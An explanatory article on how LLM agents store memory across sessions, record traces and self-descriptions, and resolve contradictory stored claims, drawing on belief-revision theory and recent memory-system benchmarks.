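# Memory and self-monitoring in LLM agents: recording contradictions and past errors

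## What an agent remembers and what it can say about itself

A large language model is a program that continues text. An *agent* is such a model working toward a goal over many steps. At each step it proposes an action, such as a database query or a file edit, and receives the result, which it uses to propose the next action. The model cannot carry out these actions itself, so software called the *harness* runs the tools, collects their results and assembles the text that the model receives at each step. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and finds that their harnesses, which it calls scaffolds, differ widely. They range from giving the model no tools to call to offering 37 kinds of action, and between them they use seven strategies for shortening a history that has grown too long. What an agent retains from its work therefore depends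 on its harness as well as its model.

A model produces text using its weights, the numbers that training fixed and that ordinary use leaves unchanged, and its *context window*, the limited stretch of text it can take in at one time. The window holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the tool results. Each new session starts with the same weights and a fresh window, so the agent loses what it found out earlier unless software saves it as text and puts it back in the window. For an agent, memory means this saving and putting back, and the *memory store* is the files or database that hold the text between sessions. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research prototype that has no memory store. Ark's harness lists every tool the agent has run, with the arguments and the output, partly so that the agent does not repeat itself. The harness does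 not save the list to disk, so each new execution starts with an empty one.

An agent can also lose material in the middle of a session. When a history grows too long, many harnesses compact it, usually by replacing the older part with a summary. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 16 runs of a small coding agent whose harness compacts once a prompt reaches 14,336 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Thirteen runs reached that limit. Across the runs, the agent exactly repeated an earlier file read, command or question 83 times, and 53 of those repeats came after a compaction. This is consistent with the agent having lost track of its own work, but there is also more earlier work to repeat late in a long run, so compaction may not explain all 53.

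### Writing, managing and reading

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes agent memory as a loop in which an agent writes to its store, manages its contents, and reads from it before acting. In an invented example of this loop, an agent at a New York firm exports each day's orders to the accounting department overnight. For 3 March, the accounting system expects 4,380 orders, but the agent's file contains 4,112, so an automatic check rejects it. The database stores times in UTC, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter, and the agent queried 3 March without converting the date. The query therefore missed orders from the evening of 3 March and included orders from the evening before.

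*Writing* comes at the end of the run, when the harness prompts the model for anything worth keeping. The model outputs "Export of 3 March failed the row check. Order times are in UTC. Convert the date range first," and the harness saves the text. This division of labour is common. It is explicit in *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), an experiment on agent memory in which the model only proposes entries and the software around it stores, labels and retrieves them.

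*Managing* means fitting the new note to the old ones. If the store already holds the sentence "Order times are in New York time" and the new note contradicts it, some step has to detect the conflict and replace the older entry, or the agent will keep both. Mem0, a widely used open-source memory framework, uses a separate model call for this. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the call compares each new fact with the five most similar facts in the store and chooses, for each pair, whether to add, update, delete or do nothing.

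*Reading* happens the next night. The harness either loads the whole file of notes into the context window or searches it for entries that resemble the task. Mem0 retrieves the five most similar facts, using a numerical measure that needs no model call. If the note about UTC is loaded or retrieved, the model can use it when writing the query. The agent then draws on the query's result when it next writes to memory. Du points out that this loop is dangerous because the agent's decisions determine what enters the store and the store shapes later decisions, so one bad entry can spoil many later steps.

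The loop can also fail to start when a harness offers memory as a set of tools and leaves the model to call them, as many do. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested this setup with coding agents whose instruction files contained 32 mentions of memory. Across five runs that began with an empty store, no agent wrote more than one note. In another run, the store already held four notes relevant to the task, but the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the harness added notes to the context automatically, the agent in one run looked up a note, deleted one that its own work had made obsolete, and wrote a new one. These are few runs, but they are enough reason not to assume that an agent with a memory store has used it.

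### From 2023 to current products

Early agents such as ReAct, AutoGPT and BabyAGI had no lasting memory and relied only on the current prompt and context window (*Memory as Asset*, 2026). Three 2023 papers set the pattern for later work. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman et al.) had a model write a short reflection after each failed attempt and read it before the next. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris et al.) gave 25 characters in a simulated town a running record of their experiences, from which the model periodically drew more general conclusions. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al.) treated the context window like a computer's main memory and outside storage like its disk, and let the model move text between the two.

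Current products mostly keep notes as plain text or as short extracted facts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses plain text. According to Claude Code Docs' *How Claude remembers your project*, the user writes standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the model writes its own notes in a separate directory. Every session loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file in that directory, and the model opens more detailed files as needed. The user can read, edit or delete all of it. In June 2026 the documentation listed build commands and debugging insights as typical contents of the model's notes. By September it listed the user's preferences and corrections, along with project context that the code does not reveal, which puts more weight on what a person has told the agent.

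AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of such products, describes other arrangements. OpenAI offers stored conversations that include tool calls and their outputs. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, stores the state of an unfinished job separately from facts meant for later jobs. Before compacting a conversation, OpenClaw, another agent, can prompt the model to save important information to files. AAIF also warns against mixing conventions that a project's maintainers approved with an agent's own inferences, because the inferences can then be treated as more authoritative than they should be.

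A human reviewer may discard most of the notes an agent takes. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) gives figures from one software project that ran for eight months almost entirely through Claude Code. The memory system captured 154 decisions and 186 dead ends, and the human operator confirmed 59 of the decisions (38%) and 47 of the dead ends (25%) for the permanent record. The rejected entries were not necessarily false, since a note can be true and still not worth carrying into every later session.

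### Four kinds of record

The notes from the export job contain several kinds of statement, which differ in who writes them and what it would take to refute them.

| Record | In the export case | Who writes it | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | The query, the 4,112 rows it returned, the failed check | The harness | A second system's log of the same run, such as the database's own |
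| Claim about the world | "Order times are in UTC" | Usually the model, sometimes a person | The database settings, or one order whose local time a clerk can confirm |
| Lesson | "Convert the date range first" | The model | A rerun of the same export with only that change |
| Self-description | "I tend to miss time zones" | The model | A count, over many traces, of tasks that involved time zones |

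The *trace* is the complete machine-made record of a run: inputs, actions, tool results and outputs. The harness is well placed to write it because every model request and tool call passes through the harness. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a recorder outside the model captures each model call as it leaves the harness and converts the whole run into a common log of turns, messages and tool executions. A trace can still mislead, because it may have gaps or someone may have altered it afterwards. It also includes everything the model wrote, so it can prove that the model produced the sentence "I have checked the time zone" without proving that any check took place. For this reason, the data format in *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of coding agents, separates tool outputs from the model's own text and labels that text "not verified reasoning".

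Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generalise the point in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of agent records. They classify each link in a record by how it came to exist. A link is "instrumented" if the harness emitted it during the run, "inferred" if a person or a model judged it afterwards, and "declared" if the agent reported it about itself. They rank declared links as the weakest. In the export case, the row count is instrumented and the model's account of why the count was wrong is declared, even though both may appear in the same log.

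A *claim about the world* is the easiest of the model's own entries to test, because it describes something outside the agent. It can also go out of date. If the firm migrates its database and switches to local time, the entry about UTC becomes false even though no one has edited it.

A *lesson* is a short text on what went wrong or right and what to do next time, based on a diagnosis of the cause. "Convert the date range first" is good advice only if the missing conversion caused the mismatch. If a clerk had also entered a batch of orders by hand that never reached the database, the agent could follow its lesson exactly the next night and still fail the same check. Telling the actual cause from a merely plausible one takes a rerun, or something close to one. Shinn and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their method relies on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no formal guarantee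 of success.

A *self-description* is any statement an agent makes about its own abilities, errors or reasons. Some self-descriptions are assigned and need no evidence, such as the persona that Packer and colleagues keep in a reserved part of the context window, along with facts about the user. "I tend to miss time zones" does need evidence, because "tend" is a claim about a rate, which one bad night cannot establish. A reader would need to know how many tasks called for a time-zone conversion, how many of those the agent got wrong, and whether it gets other things wrong just as often. If the firm moves the job to a newer model, the sentence stays in the file, but "I" now refers to a system that did not make the mistakes.

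### "I tend to miss time zones"

Such an entry could be useful in two ways. It could improve the agent's *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. An operator can similarly ask an agent for its chance of success before each task and compare the answers with the results. An agent that does miss time zones, and has that fact in its context, should give itself a lower chance on the night the clocks change. The entry could also help with *self-correction*, which means finding and repairing one's own errors, either during a run or in a later one. An agent that has read the entry could convert the dates and then check the conversion before sending the file.

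A false entry makes the agent underrate itself on tasks it handles well and check the wrong things, while its real weakness (perhaps it never confirms that the upload finished) goes unrecorded.

Suppose two memory stores both contain the sentence "I tend to miss time zones". The first entry is based on forty exports with nine failures, and the traces show that seven of the nine came from a missed conversion. The model wrote the second after a single failure, when the harness prompted it to say what it had learned about itself. Only the first summarises evidence, but a language model can produce such a sentence on request whether or not it has a record to draw on. A typical store does little to help a reader tell the two apart. In the plain store that *Ask, Forget, Repair* uses as its baseline, entries carry no source, and an entry that merges several older ones looks like a new note.

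Most of what follows is about whether entries of the first kind make an agent better calibrated or less likely to repeat a mistake, and whether someone outside the system can find out which kind a store contains.

One early remedy, used in Park and colleagues' simulated town, was to make the model cite the numbered records behind each general conclusion and to store those references with the conclusion. For example, the character Klaus Mueller's belief that he was dedicated to his research on gentrification had pointers to four records. A reader can check those records and disagree with the conclusion. Such checks can be useful because the characters sometimes embellished what they knew, though they seldom invented whole experiences. One character knew that a neighbour was running for mayor and added that the neighbour would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed.

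Pointers are of limited help because the model chooses them. In Wang and colleagues' terms, they are declared links, and a declared citation may not support the sentence it accompanies. Four genuine records of Klaus studying are decent grounds for calling him studious, but four genuine records of failed exports would not show that an agent tends to miss time zones unless somebody also looked at the exports that succeeded.

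## Storing claims that contradict each other

A citation lets a reader check a claim, but it does not show an agent which of two cited claims to use. Two stored claims *contradict* each other if they cannot both be true of the same subject at the same time and in the same context. For example, "Order times are in UTC" contradicts "Order times are in New York time" if both describe the firm's live database today. Both can be true if one describes a test copy or the system the firm used last year.

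### One deadline, two dates

Suppose the firm also owes its auditors a file. On 10 March, the agent reads a project plan issued that day, which gives the due date as 15 April. On 20 March, the firm's controller sends an email that gives the due date as 1 May, and the agent reads it on 24 March. On 2 April, a clerk asks when the file is due. The agent's answer depends on what the memory software did with the second date on 24 March.

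| Policy | Contents of the store on 2 April | Answer to the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | Due 1 May (saved 24 March) | "1 May." |
| Append | Due 15 April (saved 10 March)<br>Due 1 May (saved 24 March) | Either date or both, depending on which entries the search retrieves and which one the model follows |
| Close the old claim's period of validity | Due 15 April (from the plan; true 10 to 20 March; saved 10 March, retired 24 March)<br>Due 1 May (from the email; true from 20 March; saved 24 March) | "1 May. Until 20 March it was 15 April." |
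| Keep both as contested | Due 15 April (from the plan, 10 March; contested)<br>Due 1 May (from the email, 20 March; contested) | "The plan gives 15 April and the controller's email gives 1 May. I can't tell which is right." |

If the auditors moved the deadline, overwriting gives the right answer and takes the least space. But the controller may have copied the date from last year's timetable, in which case the file is still due on 15 April. Overwriting then gives the wrong answer and deletes the entry that could have exposed the error. Closing the old date's period of validity gives the same wrong answer and falsely records that the deadline moved on 20 March, but it keeps the old date and its source, so a person can restore them. Marking the deadline as contested avoids the wrong date but gives no date, so somebody has to phone the auditors even if the email was correct.

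Appending preserves both claims, but the agent has to choose between them each time it reads them, so the clerk could get different answers on Monday and Tuesday. Some systems postpone this choice deliberately. According to *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), APEX-MEM never changes old entries and works out the current state when a question arrives, while MemStrata replaces old entries by a fixed rule.

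The policy with validity periods records both when a claim was true and when the store held it. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls these valid time and transaction time. If the agent told someone on 22 March that the file was due on 15 April, the answer was already out of date, but it agreed with everything the agent had read. If each entry had only one date, someone checking the agent's conduct afterwards could not tell this case from one in which the agent ignored its own memory.

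### Reasons, minimal change and "told both"

Researchers worked on conflicting beliefs in computer programs long before language models. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores the reasons, or justifications, for each belief. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds, and otherwise "out". Each justification lists other beliefs that must be in and can also list beliefs that must be out. For example, an agent could believe "due 15 April" because "the plan gives 15 April" is in and "the auditors have changed the date" is out. From the due date, it could infer that it should start compiling the file on 8 April. If the agent then learns that the auditors have changed the date, both "due 15 April" and "start on 8 April" go out. When two beliefs that are both in contradict each other, the program traces their justifications back to the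 underlying assumptions, withdraws one of them, and records the failed combination so that it does not try it again.

Agent memory often keeps the links between claims without this automatic withdrawal. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies a stored constraint whose source record has been replaced by one that withdraws it. The link to the source still works, but models that could check only a limited number of links frequently relied on the outdated constraint. A truth maintenance system would have withdrawn the constraint without a check, but it would need correct justifications, and in an agent's store a language model usually supplies them. If the model never recorded that the start date depended on the due date, 8 April would remain in the store.

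Doyle's program keeps one set of beliefs at a time. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) instead labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. If P is the assumption that the plan is current and E the assumption that the email is correct, "due 15 April" has the label {P} and "due 1 May" has the label {E}. The program marks {P, E} as an impossible combination. "The file is not due before 15 April" holds under P and also under E, so the agent can rely on it without deciding which source is right. The method needs much more computation as assumptions accumulate, because *n* assumptions can form up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for twenty. A memory store could still use the idea on a small scale by recording which conclusions hold whichever source is right.

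Neither system says what a good change of belief looks like. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson addressed that question in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), and their account is known as AGM after their initials. They represent an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains everything its members imply. *Expansion*, K + A, adds a claim A and whatever follows from it. *Contraction*, K ÷ A, gives up a claim. *Revision*, K * A, adds a claim while keeping the set consistent, and it can be defined by the other two operations:

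K * A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A

The agent first gives up enough of its beliefs that the rest no longer imply A is false, and then adds A. In the deadline case, A is "due 1 May". The set K contains "due 15 April" and "the file has only one due date", which together rule out 1 May, so the agent has to give up at least one of them. Logic allows either, since there could be two deliveries. In AGM, a selection function chooses among the largest subsets of K that don't rule out A, based on which beliefs the agent should be most reluctant to lose.

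AGM gives memory designs a standard of minimal change, under which adding one date should not disturb unrelated claims. A model that rewrites a whole page of notes to fit in the new deadline can easily violate this standard. AGM revision also always accepts the new claim, however poor its source, which is a doubtful rule for a store that takes in emails and web pages. The set K has no place for sources or dates, so the rejected claim disappears.

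In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished between *revising* beliefs, when an agent learns that it was wrong about an unchanged world, and *updating* them, when the world has changed. If the auditors moved the deadline, 15 April was correct until then. If the agent misread the plan, 15 April was never correct and shouldn't be given a period of validity. Some recent systems can record this distinction. *SodaMem* (2026) gives each fact one of three statuses: active, superseded or invalid. *ElephantBroker* (2026) uses one kind of link for a fact that replaces another and a second kind for facts that contradict each other. In both systems, something still has to determine which case applies.

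Nuel Belnap's *A Useful Four-Valued Logic* (1977) is the closest precedent for contested status. Belnap imagines a computer that answers questions from what several people have told it, any of whom may be wrong. Each statement has one of four values: told true, told false, told both, or told neither. If the file has only one due date, anyone who says 1 May also denies 15 April, and vice versa, so both dates are "told both". "Due 1 June" is told false, and "the auditors accept spreadsheets" is told neither. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a program holding both dates could derive that the auditors do accept spreadsheets. Belnap's rules block this inference, so the contradiction affects only the disputed claim.

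Belnap's values distinguish having no information from having conflicting information. An agent might answer "I don't know" in both cases, but it needs to find a source in the first and a reason to prefer one source over another in the second. The value "told both" does not record who said what or how many sources supported each claim, so a useful contested entry also needs to include the sources.

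### Finding the conflict

The software has to detect that two entries conflict before it can apply any policy. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, gives an exact test for facts stored as a subject, a predicate and an object. Two facts contradict each other if they have the same subject and predicate, different objects, and overlapping periods of validity. In Wang's example, the store lists Alice's medication as penicillin from March, and a later entry lists it as amoxicillin. Comparing facts already in this form doesn't require a language model. However, the test assumes that a predicate has only one value at a time, and patients often take two drugs. Similarly, the commercial memory service Zep uses "Kendra loves Adidas shoes" as its example of a fact in its documentation, *Context Graph overview*, but Kendra could love another brand too.

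Using a language model to compare every new claim with the entire store would be slow, so systems first search for likely conflicts. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MOSAIC. When it saves a claim, MOSAIC retrieves the stored entries closest in meaning and calls a model once for each entry to check whether it conflicts with the claim in numbers, meaning or logic. It then updates the old entry, rejects the new claim, or flags both for a person, depending on which has better evidence.

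To test this step, Zhao and colleagues planted 50 errors in clinical guidelines on high blood pressure, such as changing a target of 130/80 to 160/100. MOSAIC found 33 of them (66%), while the best of six other memory systems found 7 (14%). MOSAIC ran on a newer model than the other systems, which used GPT-4o, so the memory design may not account for the whole difference. The score also counts only the planted errors found, so a system that flagged every sentence would score 100%.

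About 60% of the misses were logical conflicts between entries too far apart for the search to bring together. In the rest, both numbers were plausible and the model detected no conflict. A mistaken deadline is usually a plausible date, so it could be missed in the same way when the wording of the two entries is ambiguous.

Memanto (Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search further. It sorts memories into 13 types, including facts, decisions and commitments, and compares a new memory only with old ones of the same type, using a similarity score and an adjustable threshold. This saves time, but it can miss conflicts. If Memanto files "the audit file is due on 15 April" as a fact and "deliver the audit file by 1 May" as a commitment, it will never compare them.

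### What current systems save

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps the original messages, which it calls episodes, and extracts facts from them as links between people, things and places. When a new fact arrives, the system searches for related facts already in the store, and a language model compares them with the new one. If the model finds a contradiction and the periods of validity overlap, the software ends the old fact's period when the new fact's period begins. Each fact links back to the episode it came from and carries four times: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the store created it and when the store retired it. This method produces the third row of the deadline table, with 20 March on one time line and 24 March on the other.

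According to Rasmussen and colleagues, Zep consistently prioritises new information, meaning the information it received most recently. This rule is risky when documents arrive out of order. If the agent had read the email first and the plan two weeks later, the older date could have replaced the newer one unless another check compared the documents' dates. The rule also lets whoever wrote last retire other people's claims. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that few works on graph-based memory address who is authorised to rewrite a relation.

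Memanto leaves the decision to the agent. Abtahi and colleagues use the same two deadlines as their example. When the store contains 15 April and the agent tries to save 1 May, the software shows the agent both entries and offers three options. The agent can *supersede* the old memory, *retain* it, or *annotate*, which keeps both with a flag for human review. An agent that always chose "supersede" would make Memanto a newest-wins system. Superseded entries stay in the store, and a user can ask for the store's contents as of an earlier date. The agent can therefore produce either of the last two rows of the table, or keep 15 April, but the procedure gives it no new evidence about which date is right.

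Memanto scored 89.8% and 87.1% on two tests of memory for long conversations. The experiments varied the prompts, the model and the number of entries retrieved, but never switched off the conflict step, so these scores do not show whether that step helped.

Hindsight, a memory system described by Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025) in *Hindsight is 20/20*, separates claims by kind before any conflict arises. Its store has four parts, for facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, summaries of people and things, and opinions. Every entry records its text, its type, when the event it describes started and ended, and when someone mentioned it. An opinion also has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which the software adjusts when supporting or opposing evidence arrives. One example in the paper is the opinion that Python is better for data science, with a confidence of 0.85.

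Under this scheme, "the controller's email gives 1 May" is stored as a fact and "the controller is careless with dates" as an opinion. The separation helps a reader see which entries are the agent's own conclusions, though a language model does the sorting and can store an opinion as a fact. It helps less with the deadline itself, because both dates would be stored as facts about the world, and the confidence score is meant for opinions, so the agent can't use it to choose between them.

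The score also doesn't measure the chance of being right. Latimer and colleagues let users set how sceptical, literal and empathetic an agent is. These settings shape its opinions, so two agents with the same facts can reach opposite views on remote work. Existing opinions can also shape new ones. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), when Hindsight reflects on its memories, it considers opinions and summaries before raw facts, then writes new beliefs back to the store.

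*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory shared by several agents that explicitly records the state of a dispute. Each entry has content, information about the evidence, a time, a status and a key that identifies its subject. The status starts as *proposed* and can become *confirmed*, *contested* or *superseded*. Simple rules look for mechanical conflicts, such as two bookings of the same resource at the same time, and the software calls a language model only for conflicts that rules cannot settle.

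In the version for software projects, the key combines the thing described, its property, the code branch and the environment, so a setting on the test server does not conflict with a different setting on the live one. If two values share a key, the software compares fixed weights for their evidence. A code change counts 60, an observation of the running system 40, a human note 12 and an observation already known to be stale 4. A claim tied to a recorded change in the code gets 40 more. The stronger claim becomes current, and a weaker new claim is stored as contested. If the weights are equal, the more recent claim wins, and a model judges only if recency does not settle the conflict. If the plan and the email were treated as human notes, they would tie at 12, and 1 May would win because that claim is more recent. The weights can prevent a stale note from displacing a fact taken from the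 code, but they do not reflect how carefully an email was written.

When a language model decides which of two conflicting claims wins, the store should also keep its verdict. The model can pick a different winner if asked again, so an auditor who reruns the comparison may be unable to reproduce what the agent believed. TOKI saves the winning claim as a current row and the loser as an audit row, together with the rule that decided between them. It also logs the judge's verdict, the facts the judge read, the prompt, the model and the settings. Wang proves that replays need such a log to give consistent results within the paper's formal model of a database, and reports that none of the deployed systems examined keeps one.

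### Does resolving conflicts improve answers?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested LatticeMind on 75 questions from ConflictBank, a collection in which several sources give incompatible answers. Three agents each read one source, labelled A, B or C so that no method could simply trust the one called "authoritative". LatticeMind answered 97% of the questions correctly. Of the methods that combine answers, a majority vote among the agents did best, with 61%. A model that judged the answers scored 60%, and a debate between agents scored 45%. A single agent that read all three sources did slightly better, with 63%.

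The researchers then tested the system on 50 questions with different parts removed. The full version scored 0.96. It scored 0.84 without the rule-based checker (p = 0.07) and 0.82 without the *reconciler*, the model call that settles conflicts (p = 0.04). Only the second drop was statistically significant. The reconciler acts only on conflicts that the checker reports, so removing the checker disables both, and the two drops do not measure separate contributions. With both disabled, the system still scored 0.84, far above the 0.61 of majority voting, although the two were tested on different numbers of questions. Something else in the design, perhaps the structured record from which the model answers, seems to account for much of the lead.

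LatticeMind did worse than other methods on some tasks. On ten travel-planning problems, it met 80% of the constraints, while a single agent met 97%. In a test on the history of a real software project, it scored 0.51, while a plain one-pass summary scored 0.61. LatticeMind did better on an invented project history full of outdated notes, scoring 0.83 against 0.70 for the best summary. Most of that gain was on questions about where a fact came from and in what order things had changed, details that summaries tend to drop.

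A store that keeps outdated claims in use can be worse than no store. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave a program 160 tasks in four phases of 40 and repeated the experiment 50 times with different random streams. The program had to choose a tool for each task, and its memory recorded which tool had worked before. In one phase the correct tool changed without notice. During this reversal, the program succeeded in 31% of tasks without memory, but in only 21% with either append-only memory or *last-write-wins*, which keeps only the latest entry for each kind of task.

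Append-only memory kept the old entry in use, and that entry named the wrong tool. Last-write-wins replaces an old entry only when a new one is saved, and in this test it saved only successes. After the reversal, the program followed the old entry and failed, so nothing replaced that entry. When Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues used a different test that stated the new facts outright, last-write-wins scored 0.89 and append-only memory 0.58. Overwriting therefore worked well when the agent was told what had changed, and the weakness in the first test was the missing record of failures.

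TEPA, their own system, counts failures. Each entry has a key, a value, a status, a creation time, a number of supporting observations *s* and a number of conflicting ones *f*. The software estimates the chance that the entry still holds as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It retires an entry when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, because an entry with 20 successes would need 49 failures before it was retired. A second rule therefore retires an entry once its recent success rate drops below 0.34, provided there are at least three outcomes. The program stops consulting retired entries but keeps them in an archive, and a value can return to use if new evidence supports it. With these rules the program succeeded in 95% of tasks during the reversal, failing about two of the 40 before the old entry was retired. When the researchers removed only the retirement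 step, success fell back to 21%.

These figures reflect the memory rules more than the behaviour of a language model. The reversal test used fixed programs to choose and carry out actions in order to exclude a model's variability. A real agent might notice that a remembered tool had stopped working and try another. Retiring old claims also does not always make an agent with memory perform better than one without it. In a test with changing user preferences, the version of TEPA that tries out new entries before using them scored 0.910 over the whole stream, statistically indistinguishable from using no memory. On questions that required combining several facts, the default version of TEPA, which skips that trial step, scored 0.04, while append-only memory scored 0.08.

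TEPA and LatticeMind also depend on filing each claim under the right key. When Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's success during the reversal fell from 95% to 78%. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to do LatticeMind's work and tested it on software histories it had not seen. It compared claims and chose the right update without error, but scored only 0.30 out of 1 at extracting the claims from the notes. If the software files the plan's date under "audit file" and the email's date under "year-end submission", no rule for resolving conflicts will run, and the clerk's answer will depend on which entry the search happens to find.

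## Acting on a contradiction that memory cannot settle

The clerk who asks for the due date wants to plan some work, and the agent can help before anyone knows which date is right. A file delivered by 15 April meets both deadlines, so the clerk can start on it while somebody phones the auditors. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on the kind of disagreement in the agent's memory.

A claim is *replaced* when a newer one explicitly takes its place. If the auditors write that the deadline has moved to 1 May, the agent should use the new date. A claim is *stale* when the world has changed but nobody has corrected the claim. If the auditors mention that their office will be closed for all of April, the old deadline probably no longer holds, and the agent should question it. A claim is *unsettled* when sources disagree and nothing in the store shows which to trust, as when the plan gives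 one date and the controller's email gives another. The agent then has to ask, or find an action that works for either date.

### When the newer fact wins

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, a set of tests for agent memory. In one test, the agent receives a numbered list of facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones, with instructions to rely on the entry with the highest number. Some questions, such as which country a tool was created in, need a single fact, while others, such as where somebody's spouse died, need a chain of facts.

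On the longest list, about 262,000 tokens, the best system was GPT-5-mini reading the list directly. It answered 78% of the single-fact questions and 28% of the chained ones. The memory system Mem0 scored 18% and 2%, and Zep, another memory system, scored 7% and 3%. Both ran on an older model, GPT-4o-mini. Without any memory system, that model scored higher, at 45% and 5%, even though its context window holds only about half the list.

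Hu and colleagues call the skill "selective forgetting". *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) showed that a program with no language model can do most of it. The program recognises 35 sentence patterns, keeps the last value given for each subject and relation, and looks up the answers. It scored 80.25% over all 800 questions, which covered lists of four lengths, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.0%. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had developed the program on the shortest list, but it also did better on the other three, scoring 74.5% to Gemini's 68.5%.

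They also found 67 questions whose official answers depend on facts that the list had overwritten. In one case, the list gives the capital of India as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, but the answer key still has New Delhi. Gemini gave the official answer to only 10.4% of these questions. The answer key therefore explains some of the low scores on chained questions, though Gemini also missed 98 questions that the program got right.

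When claims arrive in a known order and the newest is correct by definition, ordinary software can apply the rule more reliably than a model. Consistent with this, *StaleBench* (2026) reports that two releases of a memory system gained 18.0 and 36.7 points from an added layer of code that returned only the newest memory about each entity, without calling a model.

### When nobody says that a fact has changed

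Sorting by date doesn't help if no entry states the new value. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios of this kind and placed them in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. In another, a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The Portland remark concerns the same attribute as the old memory, the user's home city, while the broken leg affects the commute only indirectly.

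Each scenario comes with three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, for example by asking for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week, that mentions neither the bike nor the leg. The table averages the results over direct and indirect conflicts.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
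|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the full history | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading a shortened history | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem, with GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem, with GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini was the best of the nine models that Chao and colleagues tested without a memory system. It usually recognised that a fact was outdated when asked about it, but usually went along with a user who assumed the fact was still true. LightMem was the best of five existing memory systems, and search did not cause most of its failures. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions, but failed 99% of the false-premise questions for which it had that evidence. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often compared it with the old memory, but it marked only 3.3% of the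 old memories it compared as needing an update.

CUPMem is Chao and colleagues' own prototype. When a session ends, a model looks for old entries that the new information might affect, including entries about other parts of the user's life. It marks each one to keep, retire, replace or treat as unknown, and later answers can rely only on entries that are still active. This made the agent much better at rejecting false premises. On ordinary requests it remained well behind Gemini, perhaps because its underlying model was weaker. It also uses a lot of tokens. *TRACE* (2026) reports that CUPMem with a Qwen model used about two million on average and scored 80.6% on a sample of the indirect conflicts.

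Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, handle indirect conflicts by following links between entries. If a hotel sells out, their system marks the record of its availability as superseded, the claim that depended on it as needing verification, and the resulting booking decision as historical. On their own test of 300 questions, turning off this propagation between linked entries increased wrong answers from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test also supplied the links, which a real agent would have to work out.

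It can be hard to tell whether a stored fact is out of date or only in doubt. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user has grown used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The researchers treat this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could be on holiday, so an agent that changed the address without asking would be guessing. Marking the address as unknown and asking the user about it seems safer.

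### One bad fact or a bad store

Sometimes an agent gets its first sign that a record is stale when it acts on the record and fails. Suppose the nightly export goes wrong because the agent relied on the note "Order times are in UTC". If somebody changed only that setting, the agent's notes on table names and file formats are still good. If the firm has moved to a new database, many of those notes may be wrong too, and if the agent distrusts each one only after it causes a failure, every wrong note will mean another failed job.

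Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeCouncil*, treat this as a choice that software should keep revising. For each task, their router either gives the model the stored record or withholds it. When feedback arrives, perhaps much later, the software compares the score with the record and the score without it:

d = u(with memory) − u(without memory)

The agent can get both numbers by running the unused version in the background and grading it against the same feedback. A negative d means the record did harm. If the question was too hard, both versions fail and d is zero.

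Two rules then make proposals. The *local* rule uses a record only if the latest d for that particular fact was positive. The *global* rule adds up the latest 32 values of d for all facts and uses the record only if the sum is positive. If the two disagree, the router looks at the last eight tasks with feedback and calculates

A = Σ (score from following the global rule − score from following the local rule)

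The router follows the global rule if A is above zero and the local rule otherwise. Suppose the rules disagreed on three of those eight tasks, with the global rule the one that would have been right on two and the local rule on one. Then A is 1, and the router follows the global rule on the current task.

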